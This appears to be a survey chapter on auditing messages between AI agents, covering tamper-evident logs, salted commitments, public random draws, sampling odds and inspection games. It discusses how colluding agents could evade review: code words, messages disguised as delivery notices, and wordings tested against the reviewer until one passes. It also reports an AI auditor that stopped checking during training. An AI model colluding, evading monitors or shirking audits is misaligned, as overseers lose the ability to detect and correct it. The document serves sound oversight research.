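Even then, it took several reports to raise the alarm. Someone had posted about the certificates on the forum Hacker News on 1 September, and Cloudflare's staff had misjudged two reports sent through its reporting channel on 2 and 3 September. They replied on the mailing list about half an hour after Zhang's report appeared there, and Fina revoked the last three certificates the next morning. Replies to Zhang soon listed other suspicious Fina certificates, including one for 2.2.2.2, an address registered to Oracle.

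Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice, since it runs some of the logs and a service that alerts customers to unexpected certificates. It gives three reasons why it did not. Its system failed to raise alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses. Its filters were too weak for the number of legitimate certificates it handles, which was too many for staff to review by hand. It had also not switched on alerts for all its domains because they were so noisy.

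The case suggests that the logs work but that the people meant to read them may not do so. An agent operator could likewise publish correct roots while a price agreement in the log went unread for a year. The discovery was also partly luck, because most software that uses services like 1.1.1.1 does not require certificates to be logged. Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs, and they would have worked just as well on any such software that trusted Fina.

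### Log designs for agents

The 2026 designs for agents mostly combine these older tools with a format for describing what an agent did. *Agent Flight Recorder* records eight things about each action, including what the agent proposed, which rules the software checked, whether a human approved, and what changed as a result. When one agent delegates a task to another, the second agent's record includes the hash of the first agent's entry, so an auditor can follow the task from one company's log into the other's. The design leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it.

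Logging an event with the system took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes in total, which the paper's summary reports as overhead. Logging without any protection took 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the protection added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. In the running example, that comes to 27 seconds of computing time and 240 megabytes a day. Roughly one event in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds because the system had to close a batch and sign its root. An operator could do that work in the background.

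Publishing the roots costs more, and the price depends heavily on the network used. For the running example's 1,000,000 daily messages, in batches of 100, the paper's estimates imply about $69,000 a day on the main Ethereum blockchain and $23 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Batches of 1,000 would cut both costs to a tenth, but would give the operator about a minute and a half, instead of nine seconds, before a batch was fixed. The researchers measured the processing on a test network and assumed the prices, which fluctuate.

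These measurements come mainly from artificial workloads, with a check on 38 events from real coding agents. The researchers did not test the system against cheaper alternatives such as signed summaries or timestamps. They argue that a public blockchain is worth its cost when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on somebody to trust. Two companies that trade every day can usually agree on somebody, and the researchers accept that a shared log or timestamping authority may then be cheaper and simpler.

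Individual authors have also submitted formats to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a hash chain in which each hash covers the whole previous record, with optional signatures and external timestamps. The draft recommends that the operator store the final hash of each session in a separate system and, where more trust is needed, that a component independent of the agent write the log.

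That final hash protects the end of the log, but the draft only recommends a closing record. A session without one counts as "orphaned", as it would after a crash, so an operator could cut off the last messages and blame a crash. The draft also lets an operator replace a record with a marker when privacy law requires deletion. The marker keeps the original hash, so the rest of the chain still passes verification. An auditor would see that a record was gone but would need other evidence that the deletion was legitimate. The log holds only hashes of inputs and outputs, so an auditor could not read the messages in it, and the operator has to keep the text elsewhere.

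A second draft, *AIVS* (Stone, 2026), states that changing any field of an entry breaks the chain. But its formula hashes only seven items: the entry's number, session, type of action, tool, cost, time and previous hash. It omits the inputs and outputs, so an operator could change "40 pallets" to "14 pallets" in a recorded message and the draft's verification procedure would still report a pass. Adding the two missing fields to the formula would fix the problem.

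Both documents are individual drafts, which are proposals by their authors and not adopted standards. The IETF allows people to cite such drafts only as "work in progress", and they lapse after six months unless the author renews them. Stone's expired in September 2026, and Sharif's current version, from August, runs until February 2027. The IETF's status page for the March version of Sharif's draft lists no IETF group that had taken it up. A vendor that cites either draft to advertise an "IETF standard" log is overstating the draft's status.

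### What Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires

Sharif and Stone both present their formats as ways to comply with the AI Act, whose main provision on logs is Article 12. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk AI systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its sale, and monitoring its operation. For certain biometric systems, the article also sets minimum contents for the logs, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results.

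The article does not require tamper evidence, so its wording would allow an operator to comply by keeping logs in an ordinary file that the operator can edit at will. Sharif's draft also attributes to the article requirements it does not contain, including a duty to follow recognised standards and a six-month minimum retention period, which comes from other articles of the Act.

The draft is also out of date in saying that the Act applies in full from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, amended the timetable. Its preamble explains that the technical standards companies need to comply were running late. Article 12 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, as the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article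 12* gives 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the EU safety laws in Annex I. Agents that trade surplus stock probably fall under neither annex, so any duty to keep a tamper-evident log of their messages would have to come from a contract, a marketplace's terms or another law.

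## Committing to messages and revealing them later

An operator can publish the root of a log without publishing the messages under it. The two companies in the running example could therefore commit to all 1,000,000 of a day's messages and show an auditor only 10,000. This works only if the published values reveal nothing about the other 990,000 messages and the companies cannot influence which 10,000 they have to show.

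### Hiding and binding

A commitment must be hiding, meaning nobody can learn anything about the message from it, and binding, meaning the sender cannot later open it to a different message. A plain hash is binding, but it hides only messages that nobody can guess, and many messages about stock and deliveries are easy to guess. For example, a rival who obtains the hash of "We will take 40 pallets" can hash the same sentence with every number from 1 to 10,000 and find the match in well under a second.

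The usual remedy is a salt, a long random value *s* that the sender generates afresh for each message *m*. The commitment is

C = H(s, m)

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The sender opens the commitment by revealing *s* and *m*, and anyone can then recompute C. With a 32-byte salt, a rival who guesses the message correctly would still have to find the salt among 2^256 possibilities (about 10^77) to confirm the guess. The same formula can fix other data in advance, such as the random seed of a model.

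All salts should have the same length. Otherwise, if the hash function receives *s* followed by *m*, the sender can decide afterwards where the salt ends. The sender could then open a commitment to "140 pallets" as "40 pallets" by treating the 1 as the last character of the salt.

Some designs for agents leave out the salt. The March 2026 version of Sharif's draft stores plain SHA-256 hashes of inputs and outputs "to preserve privacy". In its example of a £500 payment, one input hash begins with 9f86d081884c7d65, as does the SHA-256 hash of the word "test". The value is only a placeholder, but it shows how easily a reader can recognise the hash of a short text.

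A short salt is not much better. In *Verification Without a Treaty*, Patton and Podvig (2025) propose that a country publish a hashed list of its empty missile silos and later prove that randomly chosen ones are empty. Their sample entries combine a silo's name with a ten-digit random number. For 300 silos, there are 3 trillion combinations, and a computer testing a billion hashes a second could try them all in 50 minutes. The sample entries are only illustrative, and a real list would need much longer random numbers.

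### From sending to review

The closest published match to a full commit-then-reveal audit is NoCherry, a protocol by Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*. They designed it for private collections of data, such as the secret questions in AI tests, but most of it carries over to messages. A day's audit in the running example could go as follows:

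1. **Send.** The sender's software generates a salt and computes the commitment. It encrypts the message and salt for the recipient and sends the commitment alongside.
2. **Commit.** The recipient's software recomputes the commitment from the message and salt. If the two match, both companies sign the commitment and log it with the sender, recipient, sequence number and time.
3. **Publish the root.** At midnight, the companies compute a Merkle root over the day's commitments and give it to independent witnesses, who record when it arrived.
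4. **Draw.** At a time fixed in advance, say 1 a.m., a public source releases a random value. A formula turns this value and the root into a list of about 10,000 messages.
5. **Open.** The companies send the auditor the text and salt of each selected message, with a proof that its commitment is under the root.
6. **Verify.** The auditor recomputes the list, the commitments and the proofs.
7. **Review.** A person or an AI model reads the selected messages and looks for violations.

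One of NoCherry's two modes uses a simple formula for step 4. For each item, the software computes a number between 0 and 2^64 from the random value, the hash of the whole set of commitments and the item's own commitment. It selects the item if the number is below *p* × 2^64, where *p* is the sampling rate. Anyone who holds the commitments can repeat the calculation.

The cryptography takes little computing time or storage. On a laptop, Karamuk and colleagues committed to 100,000 items in 0.2 seconds and checked 10,000 opened ones in less than half a second. They report 67 bytes per commitment and 291 per opening, so the running example needs 67 megabytes of commitments and about 3 megabytes of opening data a day, plus the opened messages.

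The auditor can't read the unopened messages, but still sees how many there were and, from the log entries, who sent them and when. Commitments also protect the content of a single message much better than they protect facts that recur in thousands of messages. The auditor reads a sample of 300,000 messages a month, which is probably enough to work out what each company pays for its stock.

### Drawing the sample

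If the companies knew before committing which messages would be selected, they could write harmless texts for those positions. A predictable rule, such as selecting every hundredth message, would let their agents discuss prices in the other ninety-nine. The random value must therefore be generated after the witnesses record the root.

The auditor should not control how the sample is drawn either, because the auditor may be nosy or bribed. Even an honest auditor who draws at random in private cannot prove to anyone else that the draw was random. Karamuk and colleagues make this point about TRUCE, an earlier scheme for private AI tests that has the auditor pick the sample.

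The companies and the auditor could generate the random value together by each committing to a number, then revealing the numbers and adding them up. But whoever reveals last can work out the total first and refuse to reveal their number if they dislike the result. A public randomness source, or beacon, avoids this problem because none of the parties contributes to it.

Patton and Podvig want a source of random numbers that is neutral in the dispute. They suggest a beacon at the Universidad de Chile, which draws on earthquake signals and data from Santiago's public transport, or the EuroMillions lottery, which publishes its draws twice a week. NIST, the US standards institute, also runs a beacon, and it has created another with the University of Colorado Boulder that takes its numbers from a quantum experiment. If a beacon has a single operator, users still have to trust that operator not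 to leak or alter a value before its release.

NoCherry uses drand, a beacon that publishes a value every three seconds and is run by a consortium of independent organisations. According to drand's *Cryptography*, if up to *f* members may be malicious, at least *f* + 1 must work together to produce each value, so the malicious ones cannot produce it by themselves. Each round has only one valid value, so a large enough group of colluding members could compute it early but could not choose a different one.

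A company can also cheat by registering several versions of its messages and showing the auditor only the one with a clean sample. This works because changing the order of the messages or a single salt gives a new root and therefore a new selection. Karamuk and colleagues consider a party with ten bad items among 1,000, of which the auditor opens 100. The party has a 35% chance of escaping detection with one attempt and an 88% chance with five secret attempts. The paper's protocol therefore accepts only one commitment under a name agreed in advance, which for the companies could be the date. The party must register it with several independent servers, and one honest server is enough to block a second or backdated version.

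The party might still dislike the public draw and falsely claim that a server was down. To prevent this, the auditor asks every server what it holds under the agreed name and audits any commitment it finds. But a real server failure also fails the audit. NoCherry gives a party only two to five seconds to reach every server. In tests with three servers and artificial delays, 126 of 140 attempts reached all three in time, but only 39 of 70 did so when the software relied on a public relay for the beacon's current round. An audit of a whole day's messages can wait an hour for its random value, which would make such failures much rarer.

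### Checking the commitment against the delivered text

Without the recipient's check in step 2, an agent could propose a price agreement but commit to the text "Delivery is on Tuesday". If the draw selected that message, the harmless text would pass verification.

Encrypted messaging apps have a similar problem. When a Facebook Messenger user reports an abusive encrypted message, Facebook needs to know whether the sender wrote it, even though Facebook could not read it when it was sent. Facebook uses a method called message franking. The sender's app commits to the message with a fresh random key and encrypts that key together with the message. Facebook sees the commitment but not the text, adds a tag that only it can produce, and forwards everything. The recipient's app decrypts the message, recomputes the commitment, and rejects the message if the result differs from the commitment it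 received. To report abuse, the recipient sends Facebook the message, the key and the tag. The tag proves that the commitment passed through Facebook's servers, so Facebook does not have to store the commitments.

Franking must prevent a sender from delivering a message that the recipient can read but not report, and a recipient from opening the commitment to a text that the sender never wrote. Ordinary encryption does not guarantee this. With AES-GCM, a widely used method, an attacker can construct one ciphertext that decrypts to two different texts under two keys. Facebook used AES-GCM for images and videos because it is fast, and *Fast Message Franking* (Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues, 2019) showed that a malicious user could exploit this weakness to send an objectionable image that the recipient could not report. For agents, a separate salted hash is safer than relying on the encryption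 to bind the sender to one text.

The commitment or tag should also cover the identities of the sender and recipient. Otherwise someone could send an abusive message between two of their own accounts and blame a third person for it.

Franking, like signed receipts, fails if both companies want the price agreement, because the recipient's software can then accept a commitment to a harmless text instead of the real message. A gateway that neither company controls could compute the commitments, but it would have to read every message, so the companies would lose some of the confidentiality they wanted from the commitments.

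### Lost salts, refusals and deleted text

A company that loses a salt cannot prove which text it committed to, even if it still has the text. NoCherry's software derives all the salts for a set of items from one secret, which is easier to back up than a million separate values. However, a company that loses the secret cannot open any of the commitments, and anyone who steals it can test guesses against every message.

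Karamuk and colleagues count a selected item without an opening as failed, as auditing standards do with an item the auditor cannot examine. If the penalty for refusing to open a message is smaller than the penalty for price fixing, a company will refuse whenever the draw selects an incriminating message. The penalty for refusing therefore has to be at least as large as the penalty for the worst violation the refusal could hide.

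The rule penalizes honest companies with unreliable storage. Sharif's draft lists crashes and storage corruption alongside tampering as causes of a broken record, and an auditor often cannot tell them apart. Suppose an honest company's storage loses one message in 100,000, or ten a day in the running example. At a sampling rate of 0.01, each day's sample has a 9.6% chance of including at least one of the ten, so the company would fail an audit about every ten days.

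Tolerating a few missing openings would also help companies that cheat. The draw selects none of the price agreement's 100 messages on 37% of days and at most one on 74%. If the auditor excused one missing opening a day, the companies could hide the agreement on twice as many days.

It is better to keep the rule and make losses rarer. The recipient can store a second copy of each message and salt. If each company loses one message in 100,000 independently of the other, both lose the same message about once in 10 billion messages, or once every 27 years. The companies could also declare lost messages before the draw. An honest company would declare about ten a day. To hide the price agreement this way, companies would have to declare all 100 of its messages lost, because they would not know which ones the draw would select. The auditor would notice the jump.

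Deleting a selected message after the draw is equivalent to refusing to open it. Routine deletion after the audit is harmless, and salts make it more thorough. Once a company has destroyed every copy of the text and salt, nobody can test guesses against the remaining commitment, whereas a plain hash would still allow this. But companies should not delete unselected messages immediately after the draw, because a reviewer who finds a suspicious message will want to see the ones around it.

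### An escrow for arms declarations

Arms control has a similar conflict between disclosure and secrecy. Before negotiating, the United States wanted North Korea to declare all its nuclear sites and weapons, but the declaration would also serve as a target list if the talks failed. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposed that North Korea commit to the complete declaration at the start and open it site by site as the talks progressed. At first, North Korea would publish only a Merkle root, short enough to write on a piece of paper.

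The tree has a leaf for each of 151,200 points on a grid over the country. Each leaf contains a commitment either to the details of a site or to the statement that there is no site. Only 100 to 200 sites are expected, but observers can't tell which leaves describe them until the leaves are opened. If the United States suspects activity at some location, it can ask North Korea to open that leaf. If the leaf doesn't declare a site, North Korea has to allow an inspection to show that nothing forbidden is happening there, which makes an incomplete declaration risky from the first day.

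A log of agent messages could use the same idea, with a leaf for every pair of agents and every second of the day. If a pair exchanged no messages in a given second, the leaf would hold a commitment to "nothing sent". An investigator with a network record of traffic at 14:03:07 could then demand the leaf for that second. This would help detect messages that both companies left out, but only when the investigator has outside evidence of where to look.

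Philippe and colleagues also divide each site's entry into two levels. The first level contains the site's location, the type of facility and a hash of the second level. The second level contains the numbers of warheads and missiles. North Korea could reveal the first level early and the second just before an inspection. The companies could likewise reveal the sender, time and type of many messages, but the text of only a few.

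The proposal lets North Korea choose the order in which it reveals sites, although it notes that random choice would give the United States more confidence. Inspectors can also visit a site to check whether the declaration is true. An auditor of messages usually has nothing comparable to inspect, so an opened message proves what the sender committed to, but not that it is true.

### Who holds the opening data

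Someone has to keep the message texts and salts until the draw. The choice of holder determines who could read the unselected messages and who could block an opening.

| Holder | Who can read unselected messages | What blocks an opening |
|---|---|---|
| Sender and recipient | Only those two | Both lose the data or refuse |
| Escrow agent | The agent as well | The agent loses the data or refuses |
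| Five parties, any three of whom can open | Any three acting together | Three of the five lose their shares or refuse |
| Nobody until a set date | Everyone with the encrypted copy, after that date | The beacon stops working |

Leaving the data with the sender and recipient exposes nothing new, and it works well when their interests conflict. When they collude, the auditor can penalise them for refusing to reveal a message but never learns what it said. An escrow agent, such as a law firm, can open messages against the companies' wishes. But it receives 500 million tokens of both companies' business messages every day, which makes it a single target for theft and bribery.

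Joint custody reduces both risks. The companies encrypt each message's text and salt, then split the key into five shares. Any three shares recover the key, and two reveal nothing about it. If the two companies, the auditor, a customers' association and a court-appointed trustee each hold one share, the companies cannot block an opening and the auditor cannot read anything alone. Each message needs its own key, or the first opening would unlock them all. The holders have to check that the draw selected a message before they release their shares. If they approve requests automatically, the auditor can read any message it requests.

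As another safeguard, cryptographers in the 1990s proposed making each message require a large amount of computation to open. A custodian would then have enough computing power to open a few messages, but not to read everyone's.

The last row of the table relies on timelock encryption. drand offers a version that lets anybody decrypt a message after a chosen time, using a value that the beacon publishes then. Two companies could lock a quarter's messages this way and give the encrypted copy to the auditor. The auditor could later open the messages without the companies' cooperation, but nobody could cancel the opening if some messages were still sensitive. Timelock encryption also cannot limit the opening to a random sample, because the sample has not been chosen when the companies lock the messages.

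With any outside custodian, the companies might deposit a message that differs from the one they committed to. The auditor would find out only if the draw selected that message, and would have to treat the mismatch as a refusal.

### Proofs about messages that stay sealed

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show a verifier that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) combines such proofs with commitments, so that a country can show that its inventory stays within a treaty's limits without revealing the inventory. Two companies could similarly prove that the pallet counts in their sealed messages add up to the total on their invoices.

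Jing and Qi (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents*, built a system that proves how many messages of each type two agents exchanged. The agents generate the proof after their session ends, so it does not slow their messages. For sessions of eight messages, they report an overhead of less than 4.14%, but attribute it to generating the proof in some places and to checking it in others. The messages were at most 64 bytes, about a thirtieth of the average length in the running example. The system also publishes an unsalted hash of each message, so an auditor could guess short messages and check each guess against the hash, despite the zero-knowledge proof. The system checks only each message's label, so a price agreement labelled as something else would pass the audit.

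To judge what a sealed message means, the companies would have to run an AI reviewer on it and prove that the reviewer had found no violation. Such proofs have become much cheaper, but are still expensive at this scale. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved the output of a model with 32 billion parameters on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU), at a cost of 6.4 cents. This took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. At that rate, reviewing the 500 million tokens a day in the running example would require about 131 GPUs and cost about $7,800 a day, compared with less than $200 a day without proofs. The proofs would take up about 17 terabytes a day, for 2 gigabytes of messages.

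Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so they could leak information about the messages. Solberg compares Sable with Anthropic's FlashProve, which is zero-knowledge and processes about 111 tokens a second on one H100 GPU. If each message filled one of FlashProve's 1,024-token windows, the running example would need about 107 of these GPUs. But FlashProve is designed to keep the model's weights secret. An audit has to keep the message secret and prove that it matches its commitment, so these figures are only a rough guide to how many GPUs a sealed review would need.

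Such a review would cover every message without exposing any of them to the auditor, but it would be no more accurate than the AI reviewer. The proof shows that a particular model gave a particular verdict, not that the verdict was right. The companies would also need a copy of the reviewer to generate the proofs, which would let their agents try different wordings on it until one passed.

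## Random sampling, detection probabilities and deterrence

A public draw stops the companies and the auditor from choosing which messages the auditor reads, but someone still has to decide how many to draw. In the running example, a daily sample of 10,000 messages contains, on average, one of the 100 messages in the price agreement, and the reviewer may not recognise it.

### The chance of catching at least one message

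The auditor catches a given violating message only if the draw selects it and the reviewer recognises it. With a sampling rate of *p* and a recall of *r*, this has probability *pr*, and the message escapes with probability 1 − *pr*. If the agents send *k* violating messages and each escapes independently of the others, all of them escape with probability (1 − *pr*)^*k*. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

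1 − (1 − pr)^k

The table gives the results for a recall of 0.8.

| Violating messages (*k*) | Sampling 1% | Sampling 10% | Reading everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 8% | 80% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 57% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 55% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 500 | 98% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

To catch at least one of ten violating messages with 95% probability, the auditor needs to sample about 32% of messages, or 320,000 a day. If there is only one violating message, no sampling rate reaches 95%, because a reviewer with a recall of 0.8 misses one in five violations even when reading every message.

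The longer a violation continues, the more likely the auditor is to catch it. An agreement that needs 100 messages a day escapes a 1% sample on 45% of days, but it goes undetected for three days in a row 9% of the time and for a full week 0.4% of the time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same formula to repeated audits of a company's data protection. An auditor who inspects 8 of 20 controls and recognises a deficiency with probability 0.8 has a 32% chance of catching a given deficient control in one audit and a 69% chance over three.

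The book argues that better recognition and better targeting help more than adding auditors. The formula depends only on the product of *p* and *r*, so raising recall from 0.4 to 0.8 has the same effect as doubling the sample. For confidential messages, raising recall has the added advantage of exposing no more content.

The formula assumes that the log contains the violating messages, that the agents cannot predict the draw, and that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of one another. The second assumption is why the draw comes after the commitment, and the third is the most likely to fail. Suppose the agents refer to prices by a code word. There is an 80% chance that the reviewer understands the word and recognises every message containing it, and a 20% chance that the reviewer recognises none. Average recall is still 0.8, but the chance of catching 500 messages at a 1% sampling rate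 falls from 98% to 79%, and no number of messages can raise it above 80%. If the agents hide their messages well enough that *r* is near zero, a larger sample hardly helps.

The formula also assumes that the draw decides on each message separately. The size of the sample then varies, typically by about 100 messages from one day to the next. If a contract instead fixes the sample at exactly *n* of *N* messages, the number of violating messages in it follows the hypergeometric distribution. The probability that the sample contains exactly *j* of the *k* violating messages is

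P(j) = C(k, j) × C(N − k, n − j) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The reviewer misses all *j* with probability (1 − *r*)^*j*, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − Σ P(j) × (1 − r)^j

with the sum running over every possible *j*. In the running example, both formulas give 55%. They differ more in small collections. If 3 of 20 controls are deficient and an auditor with perfect recall inspects exactly 8, the chance of catching at least one is 81%, whereas the simpler formula gives 78%.

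### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose the reviewer reads the day's 10,000 messages and finds no violation. The auditor can then estimate an upper limit on the number of violating messages sent that day. If the agents sent *k* of them, the probability of catching none is (1 − *pr*)^*k*. Setting this to 5% gives a *k* of roughly 3/(*pr*), which is 3/0.008, or 375. With more violating messages than that, the auditor would have had at least a 95% chance of catching one. At 95% confidence, a clean sample is therefore still consistent with about 375 violations a day, more than three times as many as the price agreement needs.

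If the reviewer finds nothing for 30 days, the limit of 375 violations applies to the whole month, an average of 12.5 a day. The limit depends heavily on recall, which the auditor has to measure. If recall is 0.08 instead of 0.8, the limit for the same clean sample rises to 3,750.

### Spot checks of stored data

Companies that store files with an outside provider similarly want to check that the provider still has the files without downloading them all. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues proposed checking random blocks in *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (2007). The client computes a short tag for each block before uploading the file. Later, the client names some blocks at random, and the server has to return a short proof that it can compute only if it has those blocks.

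The longer journal version, *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, gives the example of a file with 10,000 blocks. If the server has lost or damaged 1% of them, checking 460 random blocks reveals the problem with more than 99% probability. The number of checks needed depends on the damaged share and hardly at all on the size of the file, so 460 blocks are also enough for a file a thousand times larger. Similarly, if 1% of the messages in the running example broke the rules, a daily sample of about 575 would reveal a violation with 99% probability at a recall of 0.8. But the price agreement makes up only 0.01% of the traffic, so catching it with 99% probability on a single day takes a sample of about 56,000 messages.

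Spot checks on files also tend to miss rare damage. A provider that changes a single bit will almost certainly pass, although one bit can ruin an encrypted file. Ateniese and colleagues solve this by adding an error-correcting code, redundant data that lets the client repair small amounts of damage. The provider then has to damage many blocks to do lasting harm, and spot checks are good at detecting that. In one configuration, the code reduced an attacker's chance of success from about one in a hundred to one in ten billion.

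No code can repair the harm from a violating message, but a marketplace can limit how much harm one message does. For example, if it caps the value of each deal, an agent has to send many messages to give away a million dollars' worth of stock, so the auditor gets more chances to catch one.

### Messages, conversations or pairs of agents

Some violations can be recognised only by reading several messages together. A message saying "the usual level from Monday" may be innocent, and so may an earlier one listing last month's prices, but a reviewer who reads both can recognise an agreement on prices. If the auditor samples 1% of individual messages, the chance of drawing both is one in 10,000. Sampling 1% of whole conversations raises that chance to one in 100 for the same amount of reading.

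Suppose the day's traffic is 25,000 conversations of 40 messages each. The auditor can read either 10,000 single messages or 250 whole conversations. The table compares the chances of catching the price agreement when its 100 messages are distributed in different ways, again with a recall of 0.8.

| How the agreement appears | 10,000 single messages | 250 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 recognisable messages in 100 conversations | 55% | 55% |
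| 100 recognisable messages in 5 conversations | 55% | 5% |
| 50 pairs of messages in 50 conversations, recognisable only when read together | 0.4% | 33% |

Sampling whole conversations works less well than sampling single messages when the messages the auditor is looking for are recognisable by themselves and close together, because the sample has to include one of only five conversations. An auditor who doesn't know how the agents will behave can split the reading between the two methods. With 5,000 single messages and 125 conversations, the chance of detection is about 35% in the second case and 18% in the third, so the agents can't bring it close to zero by choosing how to arrange their messages.

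The auditor can also draw pairs of agents and read everything that each pair sent. This may reveal a pattern that runs through many conversations, such as prices that rise after every unusually small order. But if the companies have 1,000 pairs of agents and only one pair arranges the prices, a daily 1% sample includes that pair on average one day in a hundred. After 100 days of fresh draws, the chance of having selected it at least once is only 63%. Each draw also exposes a pair's entire business relationship to the auditor.

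*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) measured how much context helps, although it used records of what single agents did, not messages between agents. An AI auditor detected 81.5% of the unsafe runs when it let suspicion accumulate from step to step, and 61.7% when it did not. Accumulation also raised false positives from 7.4% to 11.8% of safe runs. Adding a lightweight filter to decide when to call the auditor reduced calls from 1,215 to 347 but lowered detection to 72.8%.

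### Risk-weighted sampling

Suppose 50,000 of the day's messages mention a price and therefore carry more risk. The auditor could still draw 10,000 messages in total, taking 5,000 from this group (10%) and 5,000 from the remaining 950,000 (about 0.5%). If all 100 messages of the price agreement mention a price, the chance of catching at least one rises from 55% to more than 99.9%.

If the agents know the rule and disguise the same messages as delivery notices, the chance falls to 34%. It would be zero if the auditor read only messages that mention a price. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends adding random audits to those triggered by a warning sign, because agents may otherwise learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

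The random share also shows how well the risk rule works. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a check for training AI models. An AI auditor flags answers it believes are wrong. A more expensive judge reviews every flagged answer, and each unflagged answer with a small fixed probability. The unflagged answers are drawn after the auditor has decided, and neither model can see the draw. An auditor that never flags anything therefore can't hide errors from the people running the training.

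To estimate the total number of violations from such a sample, the auditor weights each finding by one divided by its chance of selection. Suppose the reviewer finds three violations among the price messages and one among the rest. Each of the three stands for 10 messages and the other stands for 190, so the estimate is 220 before any correction for recall. If the draw had missed that one message, the estimate would have been 30. Agarwal and colleagues note that a small random share prevents the auditor from being blind to part of the traffic but gives very noisy estimates.

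### Inspection games

The calculations so far take the number of violations as given. In inspection games, a branch of game theory, the inspected party decides how to behave in light of the inspections. *Inspection games*, by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, traces the subject to studies of arms control in the 1960s and surveys its later use in accounting, insurance and environmental monitoring.

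*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) uses ticket checks on Munich's public transport as an example. Passengers who don't pay save the fare but owe a fine if an inspector checks them. If the fare is €3 and the fine €60, checking one passenger in 20 makes paying and not paying equally expensive on average. Below that rate, a passenger who cares only about money never pays. But if everyone paid, the checks would bring in nothing and the operator would stop them, so neither side can settle on one fixed choice. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, some passengers still travel without a ticket. Their share equals the cost of a check divided by the fine, or 2% if a check costs €1.20.

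In 1997, Munich's city treasurer complained that the fare inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. In the model, they should break even. Avenhaus suggests the shortfall was partly because the checks weren't fully random, since regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone.

An auditor's incentives can also weaken an audit. Agarwal and colleagues trained one language model, the coder, to write code and another, the auditor, to flag its errors. Under one fixed set of rewards, the coder improved until the auditor had little to gain from checking. Midway through training, the auditor declined to give a verdict 99.7% of the time, and the remaining errors went through. In their theoretical model, a harsher penalty for the coder lets the auditor check less often in equilibrium but does not improve the coder's behavior. An auditor of agent messages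 who earns a fee for each finding would have a similar reason to stop looking once violations became rare. If a contract and a public draw set the sampling rate, the auditor can't reduce the sample but may still read it carelessly.

Fixing the rate in advance can also improve compliance. Avenhaus shows that an inspector who credibly announces a strict enough inspection policy can induce full compliance where the inspected party would otherwise sometimes cheat. The published sampling formula and public random value from the previous section are a credible announcement, because anyone can check that the auditor followed them.

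The inspector should also spend more effort where cheating is more profitable. Avenhaus adds that cheating will be concentrated there too, so an auditor who finds most violations among the closely watched messages has not necessarily neglected the others.

### How large the loss must be

Let *G* be the gain from a violation, *L* the loss to the violator if the auditor catches it, and *D* the probability that this happens. If the violator keeps the gain either way, a violation is worth *G* − *DL* on average, and compliance is worth zero. Compliance is therefore the better choice if

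D × L > G

For a single message in the running example, *D* is 0.008, so the loss must exceed 125 times the gain. If an agent could earn its company $2,000 by leaking one confidential figure, the penalty would have to exceed $250,000. In Avenhaus's version, a violator who is caught also forfeits the gain, which lowers the ratio to 124.

Sampling deters long conspiracies much better than single acts, because violations that take more messages need smaller penalties. The penalty has to be 13 times the gain for an agreement that takes ten messages, 1.8 times for one that takes 100, and barely more than the gain for one that takes 500.

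The penalty should also grow with the number of violations. An agent that has already sent 500 violating messages faces a 98% chance of detection, and one more message raises that chance by about a hundredth of a percentage point. If the penalty is fixed, the agent has almost no reason to stop.

False positives weaken deterrence because they punish honest parties too. If every flag leads to a penalty, a violation raises an audited message's chance of being penalised only by the difference between recall and the false positive rate. The loss needed to deter a violation rises from 125 to 127 times the gain if 1% of innocent messages are flagged when audited, and to 167 times if 20% are. These figures follow from a formula by Agarwal and colleagues that allows for an unreliable judge. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives the best audit policies against strategic opponents,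 but leaves noisy or partial verification as an open problem.

### Security against covert adversaries

Cryptographers use a similar idea to make protocols more efficient. In secure multiparty computation, several parties compute a result from their private data without revealing it to one another. Two companies could use it to check whether the buyer's maximum price is above the seller's minimum. Older protocols either assumed that everyone follows the instructions, which is often naive, or protected against participants who might do anything, which takes a lot of computation. In 2007, Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* defined a case in between, in which participants are willing to cheat but don't want to be caught. They had in mind companies and institutions that the embarrassment would seriously harm.

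A protocol of this kind has a deterrence factor ε. If a party cheats, the honest parties detect it with probability at least ε. The protocol does not prevent cheating, and an undetected cheater may learn the other side's secrets or change the result.

Aumann and Lindell's own protocol works by spot checks. One party prepares two encrypted copies of the computation, and the other picks one at random to open and inspect. If it is correct, the parties use the unopened copy. A cheater who tampers with one copy is caught with probability ε = 1/2. With ten copies, nine of them opened, ε is 9/10. In its simplest form, the two-copy protocol takes only twice the work and data of one that assumes everyone follows the instructions.

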